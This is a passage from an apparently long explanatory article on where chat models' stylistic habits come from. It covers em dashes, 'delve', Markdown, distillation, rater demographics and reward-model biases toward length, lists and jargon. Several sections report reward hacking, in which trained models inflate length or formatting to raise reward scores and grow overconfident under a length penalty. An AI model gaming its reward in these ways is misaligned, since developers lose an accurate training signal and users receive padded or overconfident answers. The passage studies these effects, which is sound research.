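| Model | Markdown features, plain request | Em dashes, plain request | Em dashes, Markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
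| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
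| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed almost all the Markdown from every model's output, but its effect on em dashes varied widely. Four models then received a further instruction not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none, but DeepSeek V3 still produced 1.57 per 1,000 words and GPT-4.1 produced 3.86, which is more than the average of 3.23 in a baseline of eight published human essays. Individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's highest rate was within the human range.

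The experiment measured how often each finished model uses em dashes and how well it follows instructions about them, but not where the dashes came from. Freeburg attributes the differences between companies to RLHF, but uses the term as shorthand for all of post-training and acknowledges that SFT data, among other things, also differs. Training on example answers full of em dashes would produce a model that uses them even if raters didn't prefer them, and removing them from the examples could produce a model that uses none, as Llama did.

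The study compares only one base model with its chat version. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the chat version used none. Markdown features also fell, from 28 to 5. Freeburg interprets the four dashes as a latent tendency that other companies' post-training amplifies. However, 0.49 per 1,000 is about a seventh of the human average, which is slim evidence of a tendency to overuse them. Showing amplification would require the base version of a chat model that overuses em dashes, and the study had none.

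The evidence for Markdown as the cause is also mixed. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between Markdown and em dash rates is about 0.6, which fits the theory, although models from the same company are hardly independent cases. Claude Opus 4.6 is the clear exception, with the second-highest dash rate and very little Markdown. The theory is also hard to refute, because training can be said to have amplified the habit in models that keep their dashes and suppressed it in models that lose them. Freeburg concedes this.

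Other explanations are possible. Sean Goedecke has suggested that models learned the dash from digitised nineteenth-century books. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, mentions two other possible causes, edited professional prose and rewards for setting ideas off clearly, but tests neither. Freeburg's measurements show that companies' choices after pretraining matter a great deal, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 come from the same company and differ sevenfold in their use of the dash.

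### How one model's style passes to another

Distillation trains one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. Sun and colleagues' experiment showed that this can transfer style, since two base models became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Students seem to inherit their teachers' sentence structure more reliably than their exact wording. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that students copy their teachers' part-of-speech templates, but that shared word sequences are an unreliable guide to which teacher a student learned from.

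Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this inheritance directly in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. They trained each student, a small model of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on about 1,000 answers from one of three teacher models. They gave each student prompts from a different dataset and counted sequences of three to five parts of speech in the first 2,000 characters of its answers. The students had picked up recognisable habits from their teachers.

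| Teacher | Habit in the teacher's answers | Phrases from its students |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Numbered headings, such as "## Step 2" | "Step 2: Recall the" |
| Qwen 3 8B | Thinking aloud, as in "Let me start" | "Hmm, let me" |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Clipped notes, such as "Thus answer:" | "Compute product" |

To identify a student's teacher, the team built a profile of each candidate's characteristic sequences and measured the distance from the student's answers to each profile. Some candidates write so generically that they are close to every model, so the raw distance could mislead. To correct for this, the team subtracted the candidate's average distance to the other candidates from the raw distance, then divided by the spread of those distances. With a decoy added to the three real teachers, the method identified the teacher of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19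 trained on conversation. When the team removed the real teacher from the list, the method never named another model as the teacher.

Those figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the team kept only students whose benchmark scores had improved. Some of the habits also belong to the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, which users may never read. Sampling settings don't explain the result, though. When all three teachers generated their answers with the same settings, each of the 19 students still moved furthest towards its own teacher.

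The example answers passed on both formatting and phrasing. After the team removed the Markdown and mathematical markup, nine of Qwen's ten most distinctive patterns remained. None of Llama's remained in their exact form, but wording such as "Step 1: Define" was still there without the hash signs. The inherited patterns were most concentrated near the start of an answer.

In a second experiment, a few hundred examples were enough to replace the grammatical habits that this method detects. Jang and colleagues took 18 trained students and continued SFT on answers from a different teacher, which gave 36 combinations of student and new teacher. The method attributed 16 of the 36 to the new teacher after 40 new answers, 29 after 80, and all 36 after 200. The attribution did not change for any student that continued with its original teacher. In a separate run with 1,000 new answers, the team removed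 the new teacher from the candidates, and by the end the method identified the old teacher no more often than chance.

### What belongs to SFT and what to later stages

Jang and colleagues also followed 13 public series of checkpoints, including OLMo 2, whose SFT data contains answers by GPT-4o, and Olmo 3. In every series, the model moved towards its documented teacher at the SFT stage. Preference training and reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened the resemblance and sometimes weakened it, but at every later checkpoint the model was still closer to that teacher than the base model had been.

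The habits that most clearly distinguish chat models develop in a similar way. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts. It scored each feature from about 0 to 1, where 1 means two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means they differ as much as randomly paired answers. Overall meaning scored 0.91, headings 0.24, openings 0.12 and closings 0.10. In the two post-training pipelines examined stage by stage, each model's own conventions emerged during SFT. Preference training then increased some of the differences and reduced others.

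SFT's share of other effects is less predictable. In Olmo 3 Think, Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning and DPO another 4%. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which was trained on broader examples, the figures were 38% and 23%. The two models aren't fully comparable, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) studied story writing by OLMo 2 with a different measure, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step. SFT reduced this number more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3% against 20.5%), but less in the 13-billion-parameter one (14.9% against 25.6%). Anyone who attributes the narrowing to SFT or DPO therefore needs to specify the model and the data.

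A more useful test is to compare how often a habit appears in the example answers and after each stage of training. If a phrase appears in 5% of the example answers and 5% of the SFT model's answers, imitation explains it. If the rate rises to 20% after preference training, the examples alone can't account for the increase.

Even a complete set of checkpoints shows only when a habit entered one model. GPT-4o had already been through preference training when it wrote answers for OLMo 2. If OpenAI's raters had favoured a phrase, OLMo 2 could have picked it up during SFT, before its own preference training. The same can happen within one company when a developer reuses highly rewarded outputs as examples for the next model.

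## What human raters prefer, and the case of "delve"

The best-known theory about raters' taste concerns the word "delve". In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted on X that a stranger's email had used "delve", and called this a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post drew more than 17 million views, and many Nigerians replied that they used the word themselves. Nine days later Alex Hern, a journalist at the Guardian, wrote that "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that the workers who trained ChatGPT had given it examples in the same language. As a result, he wrote, the system "writes slightly like an African".

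Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, quotes the column and disputes it. The programmer Simon Willison, however, linked to the column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, and called it "a pretty solid theory". *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes a version of the theory that doesn't involve raters, in which models train on nearly the whole internet and turn a regional usage into a general one.

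The rater theory depends on four claims:

- People whose English favours "delve" compared answers for ChatGPT or wrote example answers for it.
- Their English really does use the word more than British or American English.
- They preferred answers that contained it.
- Training amplified that preference into ChatGPT's overuse.

### Who the raters were

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that OpenAI has disclosed little about the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. The closest evidence is a voluntary survey of the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors responded, and Ouyang and colleagues report that 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe had one respondent each. None was Nigerian or Kenyan. In a similar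 survey for an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45% of the raters were American and 30% Filipino.

About half of the InstructGPT contractors didn't answer the survey, and OpenAI may have hired quite different people for ChatGPT. The figures therefore don't rule out Nigerian raters, but they are no reason to assume there were any.

The best-documented work done in Africa for ChatGPT was labelling toxic text. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, found that about three dozen workers at an outsourcing firm in Kenya had labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector of toxic text. This labelling didn't involve choosing the better of two chat answers, so there is no obvious way it could have passed a preference for "delve" to the model.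 The firm delivered its last batch in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South* quotes a rater in Nigeria who worked for Hugo, a Chicago firm that hires mostly university-educated annotators overseas. This makes the theory plausible, but it doesn't show that Nigerian raters worked on ChatGPT. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a press report on the almost 2,000 "super raters" who worked on Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic, most of whom were in the United States, according to the workers. Some recruiters look for professional English editors. In an investigation for Africa Uncensored, Arends and Cleary found job listings with titles such as "Freelance English Proofreader / AI Tutor".

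A rater's nationality may also matter less than it seems, because OpenAI looked for raters whose rankings of several outputs per prompt matched its own researchers' comparisons about 75% of the time. Instructions further limit how much raters can follow their own taste. Ugwuanyi cites a 2022 study in which annotators in six countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, felt constrained by quality rules that reflected Western norms. Such rules would discourage distinctively Nigerian expressions, but probably not "delve", which is standard English everywhere.

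### Whether "delve" is more common in Nigerian English

Every standard variety of English has the word, so the theory depends on how often each variety uses it. Ugwuanyi looked up "delve into" in News on the Web, a large corpus of online journalism. The phrase appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The countries and territories with the highest rates included Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, but not Nigeria or Ghana.

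Ugwuanyi fairly concludes that the corpus evidence doesn't support Hern's claim, but the evidence doesn't refute it either. Hern compared Nigeria with Britain and the United States, and Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still be well above both. Hern was also describing business English, which may differ from the news writing in the corpus. The corpus runs from 2010 to the present, so unless the national figures leave out recent years, they include articles that journalists wrote with ChatGPT's help.

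The high rates in Asia suggest that Filipinos and Bangladeshis, the two largest groups in the InstructGPT survey, may also have learned a formal English in which "delve" is ordinary. This version of the theory is as untested as Hern's, but it fits the known raters a little better.

Juzek and Ward's first study identified 21 words that GPT-3.5 overuses in scientific abstracts. They checked the International Corpus of English and found no sign that these words were especially common in any national variety. However, most of the national collections contain only about a million words, which is too few to settle the question for a phrase as rare as "delve into". At the rate in the news corpus, each collection would contain it once or twice. If Nigerians used it three times as often, their collection would contain it four or five times, which could easily be chance.

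Other evidence comes from Nigerians' accounts of their own English. In a reply that Ugwuanyi collects, a user called Ada Erema says that schools taught Nigerians most of these supposed AI words, and that Nigerians used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT. Pulse Nigeria quotes the novelist Elnathan John, who found it absurd that people forced to master a colonial language should now be told that nobody uses "delve" in real life. "Habibi, come to Nigeria," he wrote. These replies are good evidence that the word is ordinary in educated Nigerian English, but they can't show how much more common it is there than in London or New York.

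Several replies also discuss how the theory harms the people it describes. Hern calls it "the final indignity" that African English will sound like AI prose if AI prose sounds like African English. Ugwuanyi objects that this phrase treats sounding African as undesirable. There is also practical harm. BusinessDay quotes Farida Adamu, who simplified the writing in her thesis because an AI detector kept flagging it.

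In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer marcusolang explains the resemblance between Kenyan writing and ChatGPT's without referring to human raters. Kenyan pupils used to sit a forty-minute English composition paper that could decide which secondary school they entered. Teachers drilled them in lists of "wow words", linking phrases and balanced sentences. marcusolang argues that the exam rewarded the formal English of the British Empire, which language models also learned from two centuries of books and official documents.

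That explanation is probably incomplete. Base models are trained on the same books, yet Reinhart and colleagues found that these models stay much closer to human prose, so something in post-training must select the formal register. Raters could cause this by preferring formal prose, regardless of where they went to school.

### The first experiment on raters' preferences

Juzek and Ward listed six possible causes for the overuse of the 21 words they studied: the pretraining text, the example answers, the model's architecture, algorithms such as the one that splits text into tokens, an association with scientific writing, and RLHF. They had to test these causes indirectly because OpenAI has not released GPT-3.5's training data or weights.

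To test the pretraining text, they counted the 21 words in collections that resemble it. The table gives the rates per million words for four of them.

| Word | GPT-3.5 abstracts | GPT-4o Mini abstracts | PubMed | Physics and computing preprints | News and transcripts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 23.0 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 316.1 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
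| underscores | 60.4 | 1,048.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 1.5 |

For most of the words, no collection comes close to GPT-3.5's rate, so the model was probably not just reproducing its pretraining text. A few words are exceptions, such as "boasts", which is more common in news than in GPT-3.5's abstracts. The favourites also changed quickly from one model to the next. GPT-4o Mini used "delves" an eighth as often as GPT-3.5, but "underscores" seventeen times as often. Juzek and Ward suggest that "delves" may have declined because OpenAI intervened or because raters had begun to react against it, though the difference could also come from their procedure.

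To test whether architecture was the cause, they compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which share the same architecture. They measured each version's per-word entropy, a rough indication of how unpredictable a text is to the model, on human abstracts and on abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5. The base version scored 1.616 on the human abstracts and 1.633 on the rewritten ones. The chat version scored 1.051 and 0.886, so GPT-3.5's prose was clearly more predictable to it than human prose. This suggests that the cause is post-training rather than architecture, but the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the example answers, and the difference may be due to something other than the 21 words. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3, whose chat version scored 1.174 on human abstracts and 1.165 on GPT-3.5's.

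Juzek and Ward then had GPT-3.5 write two versions of each abstract, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none, and asked 201 participants in India which they preferred. After exclusions, they had 607 ratings of 30 pairs. Overall, participants slightly preferred the version without the words, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

Participants responded differently to "delve" than to the other words. In half of the pairs, the wordy version used it in the opening sentence, as in "This study delves into". Participants chose the plainer version in these pairs about 58% of the time (p = 0.02). In the other pairs, they chose the wordy version about 52% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI.

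The experiment is inconclusive, as the researchers acknowledge. They decided to separate the "delve" pairs only after noticing how many there were. With roughly 300 ratings in each half, chance alone would typically move a percentage by about three points, enough to hide a subtle preference. GPT-3.5 was also required to insert the words, which sometimes produced awkward phrases such as "advancements in comprehending", so participants may have rejected the bad writing and not the words. A more basic problem with using the experiment to test Hern's theory is that it measured reactions in 2024, after "delve" had become notorious, while the raters who shaped ChatGPT made their choices before anyone associated the word with AI.

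### The second experiment

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided some of these problems. They had the base and chat (Instruct) versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, then looked for words that the chat version used more often than the base version.

"Nuanced" rose the most, by 8,342%, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The base version's text ran to only 2.3 million words, so the lower figure represents one or two uses. Another one or two would have halved the percentage, though the increase itself is beyond doubt. "Underscore", which the base version used more often, rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million. A few words, such as "radar", were on the list because some of the abstracts happened to be about them. Of the 32 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots, 28 were on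 the list. Of the 814 words that the chat version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more frequent in the chat version's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

The next step was to make pairs of abstracts that differed in these words and in little else. Juzek and Ward gave the chat version keywords from 50 real abstracts and had it write 500 abstracts from each set. They scored every result by adding up its words' increases:

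score of a word = percentage increase from base to chat ÷ 1,000

On this scale, "underscore" adds 2.8 to an abstract's score and "nuanced" adds 8.3. The researchers paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts for each set of keywords, then kept the 30 pairs with similar lengths and the largest score gaps. The higher-scoring abstracts in these pairs averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7.

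Of the 400 participants, 90% were in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, all in countries where English is official or widely used. Each judged 20 of the pairs. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, participants chose the wordy version over the plain one 52.4% of the time.

The study is often relevant to discussions of "delve", but it doesn't test that word. Before making the pairs, Juzek and Ward discarded every abstract that contained any of the 21 words from their first study, because participants might recognise those words. The result therefore concerns less famous words.

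The evidence that the preference exists is also weaker than the published statistics suggest. A chi-square test gave p < 0.01, but that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, when each participant supplied about 20 of them and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It estimated the preference at 0.524, with a z-score of 33.2. That z-score appears to measure the distance from zero, but 0.5 is the value that would indicate no preference. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. If there were no preference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

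The results for "nuanced" don't fit the theory well either. Participants chose the wordy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. If raters' preferences explain why the chat version uses these words, "nuanced" should be among the most popular, because its use increased most. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may also have become suspicious by 2025, but they noticed the pattern only after seeing the data.

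A further complication is that Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants (46.8%), most for failing attention checks and some for answering faster than they could have read. Online studies often lose that many, and careless answers would only have diluted a real preference. But Juzek and Ward also suggest that hurried raters use impressive words as a shortcut for judging quality. If so, the exclusions may have removed some of the people most like working raters.

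Finally, raters may not have caused the increase from the base version to the chat version. Meta also trained the chat version on example answers, and "nuanced" could have come from those. Juzek and Ward consider this unlikely because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse. However, Sun and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT dialogues showed that example answers alone can change a model's habits.

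### From a preference to overuse

A 52.4% preference, even if real, would be tiny compared with the overuse it is supposed to explain. "Delves" was about 570 times as common in GPT-3.5's output as in PubMed abstracts. National varieties of English are unlikely to differ by nearly that much, so raters who wrote "delve" into example answers at their usual rate couldn't have produced the overuse. Training would have had to amplify the habit enormously. A later section explains how training can amplify a slight preference, but only OpenAI could check whether this happened with "delve", because the comparisons and the reward model are private.

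The Africa-specific part of the theory also needs a comparison that neither experiment made. Juzek and Ward recruited only in India for the first and only in Africa and Southeast Asia for the second. A finding that people in Lagos choose the wordy version 52% of the time would support Hern only if people in London or Chicago chose it less often. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing the same pairs to participants in Nigeria, the Philippines, Britain and the United States.

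### How raters differ from users

Raters' choices may also reflect factors unrelated to their country, such as age. About three-quarters of the InstructGPT raters who answered the survey were under 35, and nearly all of the 21 words were becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared. Juzek and Ward suggest that models may be speeding up an ordinary generational change in language. The task itself may also matter, since people who skim unfamiliar text for pay may rely on surface cues to judge its quality. Typicality bias, a general liking for familiar-sounding text, could also affect raters anywhere.

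Raters also know less than users about what an answer is for. Ouyang and colleagues note that their raters judged answers to prompts other people had written and had to guess what those people wanted. The researchers' preferences also influenced the ratings, through the instructions and through a chat room where they answered raters' questions. The customers who supplied most of the prompts were not typical users, as OpenAI's waiting list for access began with its own employees.

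Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their raters' preferences were peculiar to that group. They hired more people from the same suppliers, without giving them the screening test, and these people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly. This is reassuring about overall quality but is weak evidence about vocabulary, because raters will prefer an answer that follows the instruction, with or without "delve", to one that ignores it.

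For an overused word, the most important difference between raters and users may be how many answers each person reads. A rater compares a few answers to one prompt, and "delve" is fine in any one of them. A regular user may see it in dozens of answers on unrelated subjects and get sick of it. Raters who compare answers one prompt at a time can't object to that repetition, even if it would annoy them just as much.

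## How reward models exaggerate preferences about style

A reward model can turn a slight tendency in raters' choices into something close to a rule. Length is the best-known case. In WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 comparisons between long answers to questions, raters preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to score sets of eight answers to the same prompt. The scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with answer length.

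### How a surface feature comes to stand for quality

A reward model learns whatever best separates preferred answers from rejected ones. As in SFT, features that appear in answers on every subject are the easiest to learn. If the preferred answers are even slightly longer, or use slightly more bullet points or bold type, the reward model treats these features as signs of quality.

Singhal and colleagues found signs of this when they tracked the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the models had apparently learned little from them. In the pairs they ranked confidently, the models mostly scored the longer answer higher, both when their ranking matched the rater's choice and when it didn't.

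Some of the exaggeration comes from the way developers use the scores. Suppose a reward model scores answers only on whether they are the longer of two. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it has to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23, to reproduce the raters' 55.7% as a probability. But anyone who uses the scores to pick the better of two otherwise equal answers will pick the longer one every time.

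### Length bias since 2023

When Singhal and colleagues trained a model against the WebGPT reward model, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they grouped the answers into 20-token ranges of length and compared rewards within each group. Only 2% of the gain remained, compared with about half for technical answers from Stack Exchange, so the effect of length depends on the data.

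They also replaced the reward model with a formula that only measured how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting model beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because the answers from the model trained on the formula averaged only 118 tokens.

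These were 7-billion-parameter models from early 2023, but length bias has persisted in newer models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes writing style, especially length, as the most common target of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The extra length was unnecessary, since a version trained with a rescaled reward improved greatly on the same benchmark while averaging 1,178 tokens.

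Testing a reward model before training may not catch the problem. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a Chinese developer's report on its reasoning model, describes reward models that favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Corrections made before training often failed once it began, so the developer monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward models when answers grew longer for no good reason.

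Some recent reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a short wrong answer to a school mathematics problem alongside a correct one, which was either about 170 words long or padded to nearly 480. The oldest model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated their data to remove length bias, chose it less often when it was padded.

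### Testing one feature at a time

A correlation between reward and length can't show whether a reward model favours length itself or the detail that often comes with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore built counterfactual pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature. They used 100 queries for each of five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

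GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites and left out the original, so that both versions would contain any other traces of GPT-4o's rewriting. Three people judged each pair. They were paid participants in the United States and Britain, except that the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions needed expertise.

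The team calculated two rates for each feature:

skew = pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature ÷ all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently ÷ all pairs

A reward model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If the model and the human majority each chose the list in 60 of 100 pairs, their choices could still differ in as many as 80.

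The table compares the average skew of four reward models with the equivalent rate for people. All four models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

| Feature | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

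The rows for length and jargon show the reward models exaggerating people's preferences. The models chose the longer version nearly twice as often as people did, and the version with jargon more than twice as often. They also favored structured answers, at 89.5%, but people liked those about as much, and the models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of those pairs.

The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all five features, and in over 50% for jargon and vagueness. Two judges choosing jargon at random, one 47.5% of the time and the other 20.9%, would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reward models' choices about jargon therefore carried almost no information about people's choices. For length, the human majority is an unreliable standard, because the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three people agreed on only 14 of the 89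 pairs with a clear majority.

The team also measured how strongly the difference in a feature between two answers correlated with which answer won. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, who on the whole slightly disliked these features.

### Where the reward models learned it

To look for the source of the exaggeration, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork training data. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

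The jargon figure is more revealing, because people chose jargon only 20.9% of the time in the counterfactual pairs. The two sets of choices may differ partly because different people made them, but a simpler explanation is that technical terms in ordinary answers often come with expert knowledge, so a rater who chooses the expert answer also chooses its vocabulary. The counterfactual pairs add the vocabulary without the knowledge. A reward model trained on ordinary pairs can't tell whether the rater wanted the knowledge or the vocabulary.

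To correct these exaggerated preferences, the team took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They left the preferred answer unchanged, so only the rejected answer had the feature. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs for each feature, in some cases adding a few hundred ordinary pairs.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from jargon, where miscalibration fell by 17 points, and vagueness, where it fell by 23. The 3-point fall for length could easily be chance. The slight rises for structure and sycophancy could also be chance, though a rise would make sense because the reward models hadn't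 been overrating those features.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. GPT-4o wrote both the new training pairs and the test pairs from the same kind of instructions, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon. The team also didn't train a chat model against the corrected reward models, which would have shown whether its prose improved.

### How little data it takes

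A small amount of data can also create a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair containing bold type or lists from a large preference dataset. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted version always preferred. They trained reward models on the mixtures and tested each on 200 new pairs per format.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold type | Preference for lists |
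|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removals, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. These pairs probably had such a large effect because they were the reward model's only evidence about formatting, and nothing else in them could explain why one response was preferred. Real preference data is messier, so the same number of pairs might have a smaller effect there. The result helps explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues needed so few examples to counteract such a preference.

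The bias also passed to chat models trained with these reward models. Zhang and colleagues used several of the reward models to rank a chat model's answers, then trained the chat model on the rankings with DPO. It then used more bold type and lists, even when the reward model had been trained on the cleaned data. In a second experiment, they repeated the process over several rounds, with the reward model ranking new answers each time. One round with 20,000 prompts increased the formatting about as much as a single pass over 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. Adding a list is a much easier way to raise the score than improving the content, and the chat model has another opportunity to learn this in each round.

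### Fixes that move the bias elsewhere

Deleting the pairs that cause the bias also removes much of the training data, because formatting is so common. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold type or lists from their dataset, they lost 57% of it, and the reward model became worse at recognising good answers. They had more success with a reward model that has a second output to absorb the effect of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to about 51%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy.

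Correcting a reward model for one bias can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to remove several known biases, not including formatting. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that this is a general risk. Features such as length and confidence are correlated, so removing the reward for one may push a model toward another. In their main experiment, a length penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither side effect occurred in training without the penalty.

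Two penalties on hedging plausibly explain the shift towards confidence. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. Hedging also takes extra words, so a length penalty lowers the score further.

Developers may not notice when a bias shifts to another feature, because they often test a correction on a fixed set of answers written before the chat model is trained. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on those answers alone can't tell developers whether the bias is gone or has moved. To find out, developers have to use the corrected reward model to train a chat model or select answers, then measure features that the correction didn't target. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases,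 and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

### When AI judges replace raters

Human raters differ, so one person's dislike of bullet points can offset another's fondness for them. A single AI judge favors much the same style in every pair of responses. Replacing the raters with one judge therefore makes the preferences more consistent and easier for a reward model to learn.

Zhang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in several datasets and found that both people and GPT-4, acting as a judge, favoured longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure". GPT-4's preferences were generally stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. In votes by human users, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, a difference of 20%. In one set of GPT-4's judgements, the averages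 were 325 and 239, a difference of 36%, although the answers being judged were also different.

Formatting can reverse a judge's decision. Zhang and colleagues asked two models for the length of the shadow of a 60-metre building when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both gave the same correct answer, and GPT-4 preferred the second model's explanation for its slightly more rigorous notation. When the researchers bolded parts of the first explanation, GPT-4 preferred that one.

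Newer judges vary widely. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models two kinds of answer pairs. In the first kind, both answers had the same content, but one was in Markdown and the other in plain prose. In the second, one answer was a padded version of the other. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the Markdown or padded answer, −1 means it always chose the other, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

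| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

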